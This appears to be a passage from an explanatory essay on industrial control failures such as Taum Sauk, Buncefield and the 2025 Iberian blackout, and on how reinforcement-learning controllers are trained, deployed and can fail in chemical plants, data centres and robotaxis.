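The plant also had data that could have exposed the false reading. With both pumps running, the level normally rose a foot in seven or eight minutes. Late on 13 December it appeared to take 20 minutes. The controller stored the data, but it had no rule for raising an alarm when the rate was implausible. That same morning, a pressure gauge in the power station had shown the water 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors did. The gauge was less accurate than the sensors and of little use while the pumps were running, but its readings had closely matched theirs the previous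 winter.

The overflow washed out the embankment below the wall and opened a gap about 200 metres wide. About 5.4 million cubic metres of water escaped within 25 minutes. It destroyed a state park superintendent's home and flooded motorists on a nearby road. The control system explains the overflow but only part of the collapse. Hendron and colleagues call it "unprecedented" to routinely store water high against a thin wall on loosely dumped rock, and note that a sturdier dam in Colorado survived when its pumps overfilled it.

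### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a disabled switch

Three days before the Taum Sauk reservoir emptied, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. Tank 912 had much the same protection as the imaginary water tank in the first section. The official investigation, COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, describes a gauge that let staff follow the filling and an independent high-level switch that was meant to stop it automatically. (The Competent Authority enforces Britain's rules on major industrial hazards.)

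The tank began to fill at about seven in the evening. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), petrol arrived at 550 cubic metres an hour. At around three in the morning the gauge reading stopped changing while petrol kept flowing in, and by 5.20 the tank should have been full. More than 1,200 cubic metres must have entered in that time without changing the reading. IFSEC Global's *Poor maintenance and safety management caused Buncefield fire, report finds* puts the start of the spill later, just before six. The petrol formed a vapour cloud, which exploded and started a fire that lasted five days.

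Alarms that relied on the stuck gauge could not sound. The gauging system could also warn operators when a tank's level did not match what the tank was supposed to be doing, but an analysis published by the European Union's Joint Research Centre found that operators had apparently not set up this function correctly for Tank 912. The Taum Sauk plant also had a way to detect implausible readings but did not use it.

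The only remaining safeguard was the switch. The tank's original switch, from the early 1980s, could not be checked. The depot had recently fitted a new type with a test lever, which a technician could raise to imitate a high level and see whether the alarm and shutdown responded. The technician then had to return the lever to its working position and lock it there with a special padlock. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warns that otherwise the switch may not work in normal service, so testing a switch could leave it disabled.

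The high-level switch at Buncefield needed a padlock to work, but the padlock was missing. It looked like a guard against tampering, and the supplier had not explained its real function, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011). A summary of lessons from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, adds that nobody at the depot really understood how the new switch worked and that the depot had not formally assessed the change. Tanks there had sometimes run for months without a working high-level switch.

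Suppose a tank's ordinary controls let the level run too high once in ten years, and a separate switch meant to prevent overflows fails one time in a hundred. The tank will overflow about once in a thousand years. If the switch is also out of action for one month every year, the tank will overflow about once in 110 years, though daily operation will look the same.

The calculation also assumes that the gauge and the switch fail independently. At Buncefield they had separate mechanical faults, but the same managers tolerated both. The gauge had stuck repeatedly since a service in August 2005. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) counts 14 faults in three months, and according to IChemE, staff had given up logging them. Weak maintenance can be a common cause of failure even when the equipment shares no parts.

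The common cause at Taum Sauk was more physical. The sensors sat in the same bowed piping, so averaging their readings did not correct for the bowing. The two backup probes had also moved up together. In both cases, AmerenUE had several instruments but let a single fault affect them all.

### The Iberian blackout: protective rules that worked against each other

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. The protective devices that deepened the collapse were responding to a real disturbance. In its final report, the expert panel of ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, traced the collapse to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid drops in output and the disconnection of generators in Spain (ENTSO-E, 2026). The panel's 49 members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators,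 and its chairs came from two operators that the blackout had not affected.

Grid operators have to keep voltage within a band. Voltage that is too high can damage equipment, so a protective device disconnects a generator when the voltage where it connects passes a preset limit. This rule is sensible for the generator's owner, but generators also help to control the voltage around them. Many can do this by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth through the network without doing useful work and raises the voltage when there is too much of it. When a plant that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage tends to rise for all the other generators. Power lines that then carry less electricity can raise it further.

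If ten power plants were set to disconnect at 1-kilovolt intervals from 435 to 444 kilovolts, and each disconnection raised the voltage by 1 kilovolt, a disturbance that reached 434 kilovolts would not disconnect any plants. One that reached 435 would disconnect the first plant, which would raise the voltage to 436 and disconnect the second, and so on through all ten. Each device would have measured the voltage correctly and worked as its owner intended. A real grid is less regular, since plants differ in size and location and some disconnect for other reasons.

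In Spain, the first generators disconnected at 12.32, and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Spain and Portugal together lost more than 31 gigawatts of demand, and restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Power Peak Digest's summary of the panel's earlier factual report, from October 2025, describes the sudden loss of over 2.5 gigawatts of wind, solar and solar-thermal generation. The voltage on the 400-kilovolt network then rose above 435 kilovolts. Rooftop solar panels added to the problem because the protection built into their inverters disconnected some of them too, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

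The protective settings don't fully explain the blackout. The voltage had to rise before they could take effect, and the panel found that voltage control was inadequate. The October report also left some of the disconnections unexplained, so some plants may have disconnected without correctly following a known setting. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) describe the political argument that the blackout set off about Spain's reliance on renewable energy. At the launch of the final report, Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said that voltage control had been the problem, not renewables.

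Removing the trips would also have been unsafe, because generators that stay connected at excessive voltage can suffer damage that takes far longer to repair than power takes to restore after a blackout. The trip settings have to suit each other and the grid as a whole, so the panel examined them together with the generators' contribution to voltage control and the grid's emergency plans, as WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) notes.

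In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson describes accidents that arise from interactions among components, even when no individual component has failed. She argues that traditional accident models fit these accidents badly because they are designed to find a broken part. The middle stage of the Iberian collapse comes close to this kind of accident, although the weak voltage control that preceded it was itself a deficiency.

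### A junction that existed only in the software

Rules can also make a machine do something that people nearby don't expect. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision during a night shift at an open-pit mine. A control-room operator directed a driverless haul truck to turn right at a junction and drive round a loop to line up under an excavator. The control system's map showed the junction and the loop, but nobody had signposted or marked the junction on the ground.

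A water cart with a driver was coming the other way. The driver did not know the truck's route and tried to swerve when they realised where it was going. The truck detected the cart in its path, but at about 40 kilometres an hour it could not stop in time. The driver suffered minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

According to the regulator, the mine had released the route in the software without marking the junction or telling people about it. The truck's obstacle detection worked, but too late to make up for the missing information. The water cart had a display that could show the truck's intended path, but the driver was not fully aware of that path. The regulator listed poor control of changes to the mine's roads as a contributory cause.

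A safe stop can create a similar misunderstanding. In WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), two driverless trucks correctly stopped when a communications trailer failed and they lost their network connection. The mine sent two operators to recover the trucks manually, but both trucks drove forward as the operators tried to board. Neither operator was hurt. A truck that has stopped because a condition is missing may be able to move again once the condition returns, so the trucks were not safe to board just because they were stationary.

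Restarting after a lost connection also seems to have contributed to a collision between a driverless truck and an excavator at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. The state's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. His inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after communications outages. In New South Wales, a semi-autonomous bulldozer had hit a manned excavator in May 2019, according to the official investigation by the state's Department of Planning, Industry and Environment, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019).

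### Six types of failure

The incidents involved six types of failure, and several incidents involved more than one. The last column gives a check that might have exposed each fault before the accident.

| Type | Example | A check that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing specification | The water-supply alarm that measured only pressure | Shut off the supply and see whether the alarm sounds |
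| False reading that the rules obey | Taum Sauk's level sensors, Buncefield's gauge | Compare the reading with the pumping rate or another type of instrument |
| Common-cause failure | Taum Sauk's sensors in the same piping | Ask which single fault could affect every instrument |
| Later change to settings or logic | Taum Sauk's backup probes, the mine's new junction | Have a second person review the change, then test the whole function |
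| Interacting rules | Protective trips in the Iberian blackout | Simulate the grid with the settings that plants really use |
| Fault hidden until the barrier is needed | Buncefield's switch, the misspelt signal name at Taum Sauk | Test from sensor to pump or valve, and confirm that the test leaves everything in working order |

Most of these checks take little work, except for the grid simulation, but they are easy to leave incomplete. AmerenUE tested its backup probes thoroughly in the autumn of 2004, dipping them in the full reservoir to confirm that the pumps received the stop signal. The test showed that the original arrangement worked, but within months the company had changed the logic. FERC's staff found no formal procedure for testing such changes, and the person who made a change decided how much to test it.

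Some fixes also create new faults. The 60-second delay and the both-probes rule at Taum Sauk were added in response to false shutdowns, which cost money and wear out equipment. The new switch at Buncefield improved on one that nobody could test. Engineers who remove every false trip may remove the protection as well, but a system that trips constantly gives its operators a reason to bypass it. No setting avoids both problems, so somebody has to decide how many false trips are acceptable and write down why.

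### Were these simply human errors?

It is fair to object that people caused all of these failures. Somebody raised the probes, left off the padlock and failed to mark the junction. People also wrote the rules, so nearly every fault in them is a human error in some sense. HSE's *Investigating accidents and incidents* largely supports this objection but places the root causes higher up, generally in failings of management, planning or organisation.

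The official investigations of Taum Sauk mostly followed that pattern. FERC's staff criticised the lack of control over program changes. The Southeast Missourian's *PSC* reports that investigators for Missouri's Public Service Commission (PSC) blamed the company's management and found that the plant's manager and a contractor had moved the probes a year before the collapse. The plant's superintendent told the state's Highway Patrol that he had felt pressure from his bosses after ordering a slightly lower water level. A higher water level gave the company more electricity to sell.

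SHP's *Need to maintain operations outweighed safety, Buncefield report reveals* says the official report blamed managers who put keeping the depot running ahead of safety, and staff who lacked information and engineering support. Five companies were convicted, with fines and costs of almost £10 million, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. In Western Australia, the regulator pointed to how the mine planned and released roads rather than to the water-cart driver's reactions.

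Different kinds of error need different remedies. HSE's *Accident investigation* gives the example of an operator who uses the wrong control. Moving the controls apart or making them look different can help if the operator meant to use another one, but not if the operator mistakenly believed it was the right one.

The remote operator at Taum Sauk made neither error. He or she followed an instruction and stopped the pump at the indicated level, 0.3 feet before the controller would have. A more careful operator who trusted the same screen would also have flooded the hillside. The useful remedies were to change the sensor mounting, the height of the probes and the way program changes were reviewed.

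An error in a rule also repeats every time the rule is applied, whereas an operator may make a mistake only once. A wrong stopping level, for example, applies every night until somebody corrects it. FERC's staff found signs that the Taum Sauk pumps had routinely filled the reservoir to within 3 inches of the lowest section of the wall, and each of those nights would have counted as a success in the operating records.

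Rule-based systems can fail even when people already know that something is wrong. AmerenUE knew that its sensors had moved, and Buncefield's staff knew that their gauge stuck. Neither site had a firm rule to stop filling when an instrument was in doubt, so the decision fell to people who were also under pressure to keep the plant running. Retraining them would not have removed that pressure.

The expert panel on the Iberian blackout blamed no one, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). Its technical task, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), was to establish the sequence of events and the root causes. The panel recommended better monitoring, coordination and regulation. Courts and regulators may still assign responsibility, but punishing one generator's owner for a bad setting would not make the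 thousands of other settings on the grid compatible with each other.

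## How does a learned controller get to run a live plant?

Engineers wrote the rules in Taum Sauk's pump controller, so the plant's owner could later find the misspelt signal name by reading the program. A learned controller has no comparable text. Its designers write a formula that scores results, and a computer searches for commands that score well, usually through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. Few plants let a learned controller move their valves, and those that do have introduced it in stages, beginning in a simulator.

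### Learning to fill a tank

*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a test of the method on a rig that Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, also uses to teach process control at its training centre. A pump lifts water into the top of three tanks, and the water runs down through the middle tank to the bottom one. The controller had to hold the level in the bottom tank at 30 per cent by moving a single valve on the supply to the top tank. The water takes time to run down, so each valve movement has a delayed effect on that level.

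In reinforcement learning, the state is what the controller can measure. On this rig it consisted of six numbers: the three levels, two flows and the valve's position. An action is a command, and the controller could choose from five of them: close the valve by 3 or 1 percentage points, leave it alone, or open it by 1 or 3. The policy is the rule that connects states to actions. After each action the computer calculates a reward, which on the rig was

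R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

where L is the level in the bottom tank, in per cent. A level of 30 earns 3 points, a level of 20 earns 2, and an empty tank earns nothing. The formula contains no instruction about when to open the valve.

These terms have close equivalents in ordinary control engineering. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy" as another name for a feedback controller, so the PID formula that controlled the water tank in the first section is also a policy. An engineer chose that formula's form and gains, whereas the computer on the rig had to learn its policy from experience.

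Each trial started with the bottom tank empty and lasted 200 two-second steps. The computer updated its policy at the end of each trial and stopped after 30 trials, or 6,000 valve decisions, which took about four hours. Takami and colleagues repeated the 30 trials ten times under each of two settings and compared the results with those of a PID loop.

| Controller | Seconds until the level settled | Average level after settling (target 30) |
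|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 | 29.96 |
| Learned, sensors read once per step | did not settle | 26.56 ± 11.95 |
| Learned, sensors read four times per step | 82 | 31.36 ± 1.49 |

The better of the learned controllers opened the valve fully at the start and began closing it before the level reached 30, so there was almost no overshoot. Nobody had programmed it to close the valve early. The setting that failed differed only in how often the computer read the sensors. It presumably failed because a single reading does not show whether the level is rising or falling. So a design choice that looks minor can decide whether the method works.

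Takami and colleagues tuned the PID loop by a method from 1942 that tends to produce overshoot, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the learned controller's lead. PID also ended up closer to the target, 0.04 points away on average, compared with 1.36 for the learned controller.

### Why so few trials were enough

A good action often pays off later. Opening the valve on an empty tank earns nothing in the first seconds, because the water has not yet reached the bottom. The computer therefore estimates the value of a state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there onwards:

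V = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

E stands for the expected, or average, result. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 3 points ten steps from now adds about 1 point to today's value.

Many reinforcement learning methods need a very large number of trials to estimate such values. The rig used kernel dynamic policy programming, which needs fewer because it penalises large changes of policy and generalises from each state to similar ones.

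Miao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Control with Relative Entropy Regularization*, give the penalty as

D = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π̄(a))

where π(a) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a, and π̄(a) is the old policy's probability. The algorithm divides D by a constant and subtracts the result from the reward. Suppose the old policy opens or closes a valve with equal probability. Shifting to 60:40 gives a D of 0.02, while jumping to 90:10 gives 0.37, about 18 times as much. A few lucky measurements will not overturn everything the computer has learned so far.

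The kernel deals with states that never came up in training. It is a formula for how alike two states are, for example close to 1 if they nearly match and close to 0 if they have little in common. The computer estimates the long-run score Q of an action a in a new state s from the states s₁, s₂ and so on that it has already met:

Q(s, a) ≈ Σ wᵢ(a) k(s, sᵢ)

Here k is the kernel and the weights wᵢ come from training. If opening the valve worked well at a level of 12 per cent, the formula also gives it a good score at 13 per cent, without another trial. The estimate becomes a guess when no earlier state resembles the new one.

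### One learner for each valve

A plant has many valves, and each one multiplies the number of possible commands. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and ten have 9,765,625. The algorithm has to score every combination to pick one. In 2018 Zhu, Cui and colleagues, from the group at Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, published factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), a version of the algorithm that splits the commands by actuator and gives each part its own learner. Ten learners with five moves each calculate only 50 scores.

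The division complicates learning because, as Miao and colleagues explain, each learner faces a plant that the others are also changing. The best move for one valve therefore depends on policies that are still shifting. The penalty on large policy changes helps by slowing those shifts. FKDPP also allows only a fixed set of moves, such as the five on the rig.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), which used a simulator of the same process, lists eight sections, with ethylene and acetic acid flowing back from later sections to earlier ones. The effects of a change in one section therefore return there later. Miao and colleagues report that FKDPP did better on the simulated plant than a strategy designed by human experts, in production rate, profit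 and safety. Cui also co-wrote Miao's paper, so this is the developers' own assessment. Because the plant has so many sensors, a 2020 follow-up, *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, replaced the kernel with an approximation that needs less computation.

Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa, one of the inventors of the FKDPP algorithm, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that it needs only about 30 learning trials. That count excludes the human work of choosing the reward, the set of possible actions, the discount factor and the algorithm's constants, and of trying again if the result is poor. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* attributes a large part of the setup time for such a system to this kind of adjustment.

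The main alternative to a learned controller is model predictive control, an advanced method that plants already use. While the plant runs, it repeatedly calculates the best next moves from a mathematical model of the plant. When a process is highly uncertain, that calculation can become too large. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning does most of its computing beforehand, which leaves little for the plant's computer to do.

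Model predictive control offers more certainty in return. If engineers know how wrong their model can be, they can often prove that the plant will stay stable and within its limits. Schoellig and colleagues list no such built-in guarantee for reinforcement learning without a process model. Engineers have to get assurance from trials and from equipment around the learned controller.

### Six months of advice, then 35 days of control

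The longest-running public example is a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. JSR Corporation owned the plant when the project began in August 2020, and ENEOS Materials owns it today. Japan's industry ministry subsidised the work.

The fullest recent account is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), which reports a talk that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave at Yokogawa's user conference. Yokogawa also sponsored the coverage. The performance figures below all come from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa.

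Most of the plant was already automatic, but operators still adjusted two valves on this column about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady, since swings could spoil the product, and they wanted to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Weather changes kept upsetting the balance. Staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with the distributed control system and with more advanced control software.

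Yokogawa and the plant's engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained FKDPP on it, because nobody could run 30 trial-and-error experiments on a working butadiene column. They then examined the trained controller's behaviour, and trained it further if they could not explain what it did or if the energy saving was unclear.

For the next six months, the controller only proposed valve settings. Operators reviewed each one and typed those they accepted into the control system. If proposals arrived every 15 minutes around the clock, operators would have seen about 17,500. Control Global does not report what share they rejected, which would show how often they agreed with the controller.

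Direct control ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Sakura, nobody took over manually and the column made no product outside its specification. Yokogawa said at the time that rain and snow had caused sharp changes in air temperature during the test.

The operators were more uneasy than that record suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They left it on, and the same employee says they are now comfortable with it. Operators can hardly judge an unfamiliar action by comparing it with what they usually do, and the six months of advice had evidently not prepared them for everything the AI would do.

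The controller from the 35-day test ran only briefly. In April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, a version that Yokogawa had modified using data from the first took over. Over the following year it coped with a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C and daily changes in the feedstock. European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* reports that ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. Sakura said in 2026 that the technology had been used routinely for more than four years without the model causing any problems. A later section considers how much this record can prove.

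Operators can turn the controller off and go back to conventional control. Fixed limits restrict its commands, and the plant's alarms and interlocks remain in place. A later section covers these safeguards. Operators no longer adjust the valves themselves, but Kanokogi told Hydrocarbon Processing that staff still have to monitor the process from the control room, as they do with PID.

### What the steam saving compares

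ENEOS and Yokogawa say the controller cut steam use by about 40 per cent compared with manual control, which was the real alternative at this column. That comparison does not show how much of the saving came from learning. Part of it may have come from adjusting two valves together and more often than a person can. For example, if a well-designed conventional controller would have saved 30 per cent, reinforcement learning would have contributed only the remaining 10 points.

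The published accounts also differ on when the saving occurred. Control Global places it in the year after the test, while Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* lists the same 40 per cent saving among the results of the 35-day test. Neither gives the amount of steam in tonnes, and no independent audit appears to be public.

Yokogawa bases its claim to a world first on its own February 2022 market survey, which found no other AI directly changing valve settings in a chemical plant. The claim is narrow but plausible. Sakura's advice to other companies was also modest. ENEOS had chosen a task that still needed people and left alone the PID loops that worked well.

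The controller keeps the level in the column within about 5 per cent of its target, and staff at Yokkaichi would like to bring that down to 2 per cent. When Yokogawa interviewed them, they were training another model, with the current one as a fallback. They also want to try the algorithm on polymerisation, the step that turns butadiene into rubber, and they expect that to be difficult.

### From one column to a gas plant

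Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, has applied FKDPP on a larger scale at its Fadhili gas plant. Several learned controllers run the unit that removes acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. In such a unit, a liquid called amine absorbs the gases, and steam then heats the amine to drive them off so the plant can reuse it. Circulating too little amine leaves acid gas in the product, and circulating too much wastes energy.

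At Fadhili, Yokogawa again trained the controllers in a simulator. It then introduced them one part of the unit at a time and connected them to the existing control system, whose interlocks stayed active. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports preliminary savings of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam and about 5 per cent in electricity, along with far fewer manual interventions. The article relies on the companies' information and does not give the measurement period or the baseline. The savings are smaller than at Yokkaichi, but Fadhili's unit is much bigger, so the percentages are a poor guide to which project worked better.

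The FKDPP project began by building a detailed simulator, and the controllers could learn only what that simulator reproduced. Engineer Live's statement that FKDPP finds its strategies "without predefined models" is therefore misleading about the project, although it is true of the algorithm itself, which needs no equations for the process.

Yokogawa has since turned this work into a standard procedure, which PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes. The customer supplies two years of process records. A deep-learning program builds a simulator from them, FKDPP trains a controller inside it, and Yokogawa installs the controller at the plant. Because the simulator is learned from the records, it should be least accurate for valve movements that the operators never tried, although those may be where the savings lie. ISA's *Case Study AI Based Autonomous Control* describes another installation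 at a semiconductor plant in Japan.

### An earlier case: cooling data centres

Google used machine learning to control industrial equipment before ENEOS did, though in a less dangerous setting. Its data centres need pumps, chillers and cooling towers to carry heat away from the computers. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said that recommendations from its neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. Operators had to carry out the recommendations themselves and found this laborious.

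Two years later DeepMind announced that a new version was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible commands would affect energy use, and chose among those that met the safety limits. The local control system checked each command before acting on it. DeepMind reported an average saving of about 30 per cent. In 2022 researchers from DeepMind and Google reported savings of 9 and 13 per cent in live trials at two other sites.

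These are all company figures, and the early ones are eight to ten years old. It is unclear whether Google's data centres still use the 2018 system in anything like its original form. The case matters mainly for its history, because Google moved from advice to direct control much as ENEOS did.

### Advising, steering and programming

Most AI in process plants advises people and does not operate the equipment itself. Kanokogi said in 2022 that the vast majority of it analysed problems, for instance by detecting anomalies or predicting product quality, to support decisions by people. Honeywell and Emerson, two large American suppliers of control systems, offer newer assistants that use plant data and manuals to alert operators to developing trouble or suggest a response. The operator then decides what to do.

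In a role between advice and direct control, AI enters the setpoints and ordinary PID loops move the valves. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* describes such an experiment on the vinyl acetate simulator. After a simulated change in ethylene pressure, a learned controller read seven sensors and adjusted the setpoint of one PID loop.

| What the AI produces | What happens before a valve moves | Example |
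|---|---|---|
| Advice | An operator accepts it and enters a command | Control-room assistants, the first six months at Yokkaichi |
| A setpoint | A PID loop calculates the valve movement | The vinyl acetate experiment, in simulation |
| A valve setting | Fixed limits and interlocks may block it | Yokkaichi since 2022, Fadhili |
| A control program | A controller runs the finished program | Laboratory demonstration with lamps |

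Suppliers often use "autonomy" for several of these roles at once. Chemical Processing cites a survey by Schneider Electric, another equipment supplier, in which 400 executives in energy and chemicals rated their companies an average of 3.52 on a five-level autonomy scale. Level 2 on that scale includes PID loops, and level 3 covers corrective action within programmed limits. A plant could score above 3 without using learned controllers, so the survey doesn't measure how common such controllers are.

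Vendors of direct control do not claim that it lets operators leave the control room. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a consultant at Yokogawa, told Chemical Processing that a plant still needs a human in the loop in case the AI controls go "haywire". A later section examines how well people perform that task.

### A program written by AI, tested on lamps

In the fourth role, AI writes the control program before the machine starts. Liu and colleagues propose "AI-native" industrial control, in which an agent based on a language model would write the program from a description of the task, install it, and rewrite it when the task changes. They regard direct, real-time control by AI as "fraught with risk". The actuators would still follow fixed logic, which engineers could in principle inspect before using it.

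Liu and colleagues tried it on the mock sorting line from the first section, with coloured lamps in place of the machinery. The agent, which used the language model DeepSeek V4, received the control logic and wiring in written form. It wrote a program and started it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. The researchers then asked for a second version that could handle several types of product, and the agent rewrote and reinstalled the program. They report that every stage succeeded without manual help.

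This shows that an agent can turn a clear description into a working program for a simple sequence. Much of the hard work was already in the description, including the pin numbers for the lamps. A command that arrives a fifth of a second late only delays a lamp slightly, but it may cause damage with a conveyor, which has momentum, or a robot arm, which can hit somebody. An agent that follows a wrong description will also write a wrong program, which matters because HSE found that specification produced the largest share of control failures.

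Liu and colleagues acknowledge that language models can produce plausible but false output and that control software has to meet strict timing limits. They suggest translating each generated program into a mathematical model of its states and delays, which another program could search for dangerous sequences. The stages they report for the demonstration do not include such a check.

The second version of the sorting program also made the distinction between writing a program and running the machine less clear, because each product's destination depended on how a learned model classified a photograph. The colour of one lamp represented the type of product. In a fixed sequence of steps, a camera photographed the lamp, a vision model identified the colour, and the program chose the storage place accordingly.

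## How do learned controllers fail differently?

If the vision model on the mock sorting line mistakes a red lamp for an orange one, the product goes to the wrong shelf even though the program runs as written. An engineer who reads the program will find nothing to correct, because the error came from the model's training and isn't in any written rule.

No official inquiry into an industrial plant accident caused by a learned controller seems to be public, and ENEOS itself reported the clean record at Yokkaichi. There is better evidence on road vehicles, because American regulators require robotaxi companies to report crashes, and the regulators publish the recalls that follow.

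### Conditions missing from the training

Training fits a model to particular conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones in which the model later operates.

To bury a power cable at sea, a remotely operated vehicle loosens the seabed with water jets while a part called the cable guide pushes the cable into the trench. If the force on the cable gets too high, the guide retracts to protect it, and the crew may have to make a costly second pass. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026) describes a small model that warns operators before the force peaks. The model does not steer the vehicle, but a learned controller would depend on the same kind of prediction.

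The jets sit about 15 metres ahead of the guide. At a typical 250 metres an hour, the guide reaches the soil they have loosened about 3.6 minutes later, so readings at the front can help predict the load to come. The model learned this connection from 42 cables at the Kaskasi II wind farm, where the seabed is mostly sand. It predicted peaks up to three minutes ahead and scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

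The soil at another wind farm, South Fork, is harder and more variable, so a jet pressure that makes trenching easy in sand may come just before a force peak there. Scaramuzza and Tamburri therefore treated South Fork's 11 cables as a separate test. They point out that training reduces error on sampled data but does not guarantee low error on the data encountered in operation.

A trained model usually produces an answer even when the input is unfamiliar. On Yokogawa's training rig, all five valve movements would score close to 0 in a state unlike any earlier one. Tiny differences between the scores would then determine which way the valve moves.

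Conditions can also change gradually. CISA and ASD's ACSC list this drift among the risks of AI in industrial plants and say that a change to the production process can make a model less accurate. Suppose scale builds up in the water tank's inflow valve until every opening lets in 10 per cent less water. A learned controller keeps the valve 40 per cent open when the level is 60, and opens it 2 points further for each point the level drops. The valve now needs to be 44.4 per cent open to deliver the same flow, so the level settles 2.2 points too low.

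The integral term in a PID loop would correct that offset. Some learned controllers would too, including those that move the valve in steps from its current position, as the one on the rig did. Drift also affects PID loops, because gains that suited a plant when it was new may work poorly as it ages. An offset of 2.2 points would not trigger an alarm in either case.

The labels on the data are sometimes unreliable too. The cable-burying vehicle had roughly 650 sensor tags, and its records mixed up "depth" and "elevation", which are measured from different reference points. Scaramuzza and Tamburri had to convert them all to four clearly defined quantities. A model uses a depth value even if it makes no sense, whereas an experienced operator might spot the error.

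### What the reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning optimizes only what engineers include in the reward formula. On Yokogawa's rig, the formula included the level in the bottom tank but not the valve's movement. Two controllers that hold the level equally well earn the same reward, even if one keeps the valve still and the other moves it at every two-second step, or 43,200 times a day, which would soon wear it out.

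Engineers can add a charge for movement:

R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|) − 0.1 × |m|

The first part is the rig's original reward. L is the level in per cent, and m is the valve's movement in percentage points. Moving the valve by 3 points now lowers the reward by 0.3, the same as being 3 points off the target level for one step. If the penalty is too small, the valve keeps moving back and forth. If it is too large, the controller leaves the level off target to avoid the penalty for moving the valve. Somebody has to think of valve wear before adding the penalty, and then choose its size.

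It is unclear how often incomplete rewards cause trouble in practice, because no public investigation seems to have traced a plant accident to one. The mistake is familiar, since a reward is a kind of specification, and specifications were the largest source of faults in HSE's study.

Forgetting to forbid an unwanted action is more dangerous when a computer searches for the control strategy automatically. An engineer is unlikely to program constant valve movement by accident, but a computer that tries thousands of actions may settle on it for a tiny gain in score. The company said the unexpected valve movements at Yokkaichi were harmless, but a search that can find useful actions nobody expected can also find harmful ones.

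### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis with California's utilities regulator. Stanford CIS (2024) describes the redactions as heavy and Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants, so the analysis warrants some caution.

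The woman crossed a junction against the signal. She passed in front of the empty Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 35 kilometres an hour and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later.

A trained model in the Cruise car predicted how nearby people and vehicles would move. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses Exponent's data to reconstruct the seconds before the impact. The car sped up from about 9 to 22 kilometres an hour while the woman was crossing its lane, because the model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She did clear the lane in time, but Koopman points out that under California's road rules, drivers should slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

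The software then calculated paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It did not account for a collision between two other road users, so the car did not slow down. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently, perhaps because few training images show a person tumbling over a car. The car finally braked a quarter of a second before it hit her, because something the software could not identify was in the road ahead.

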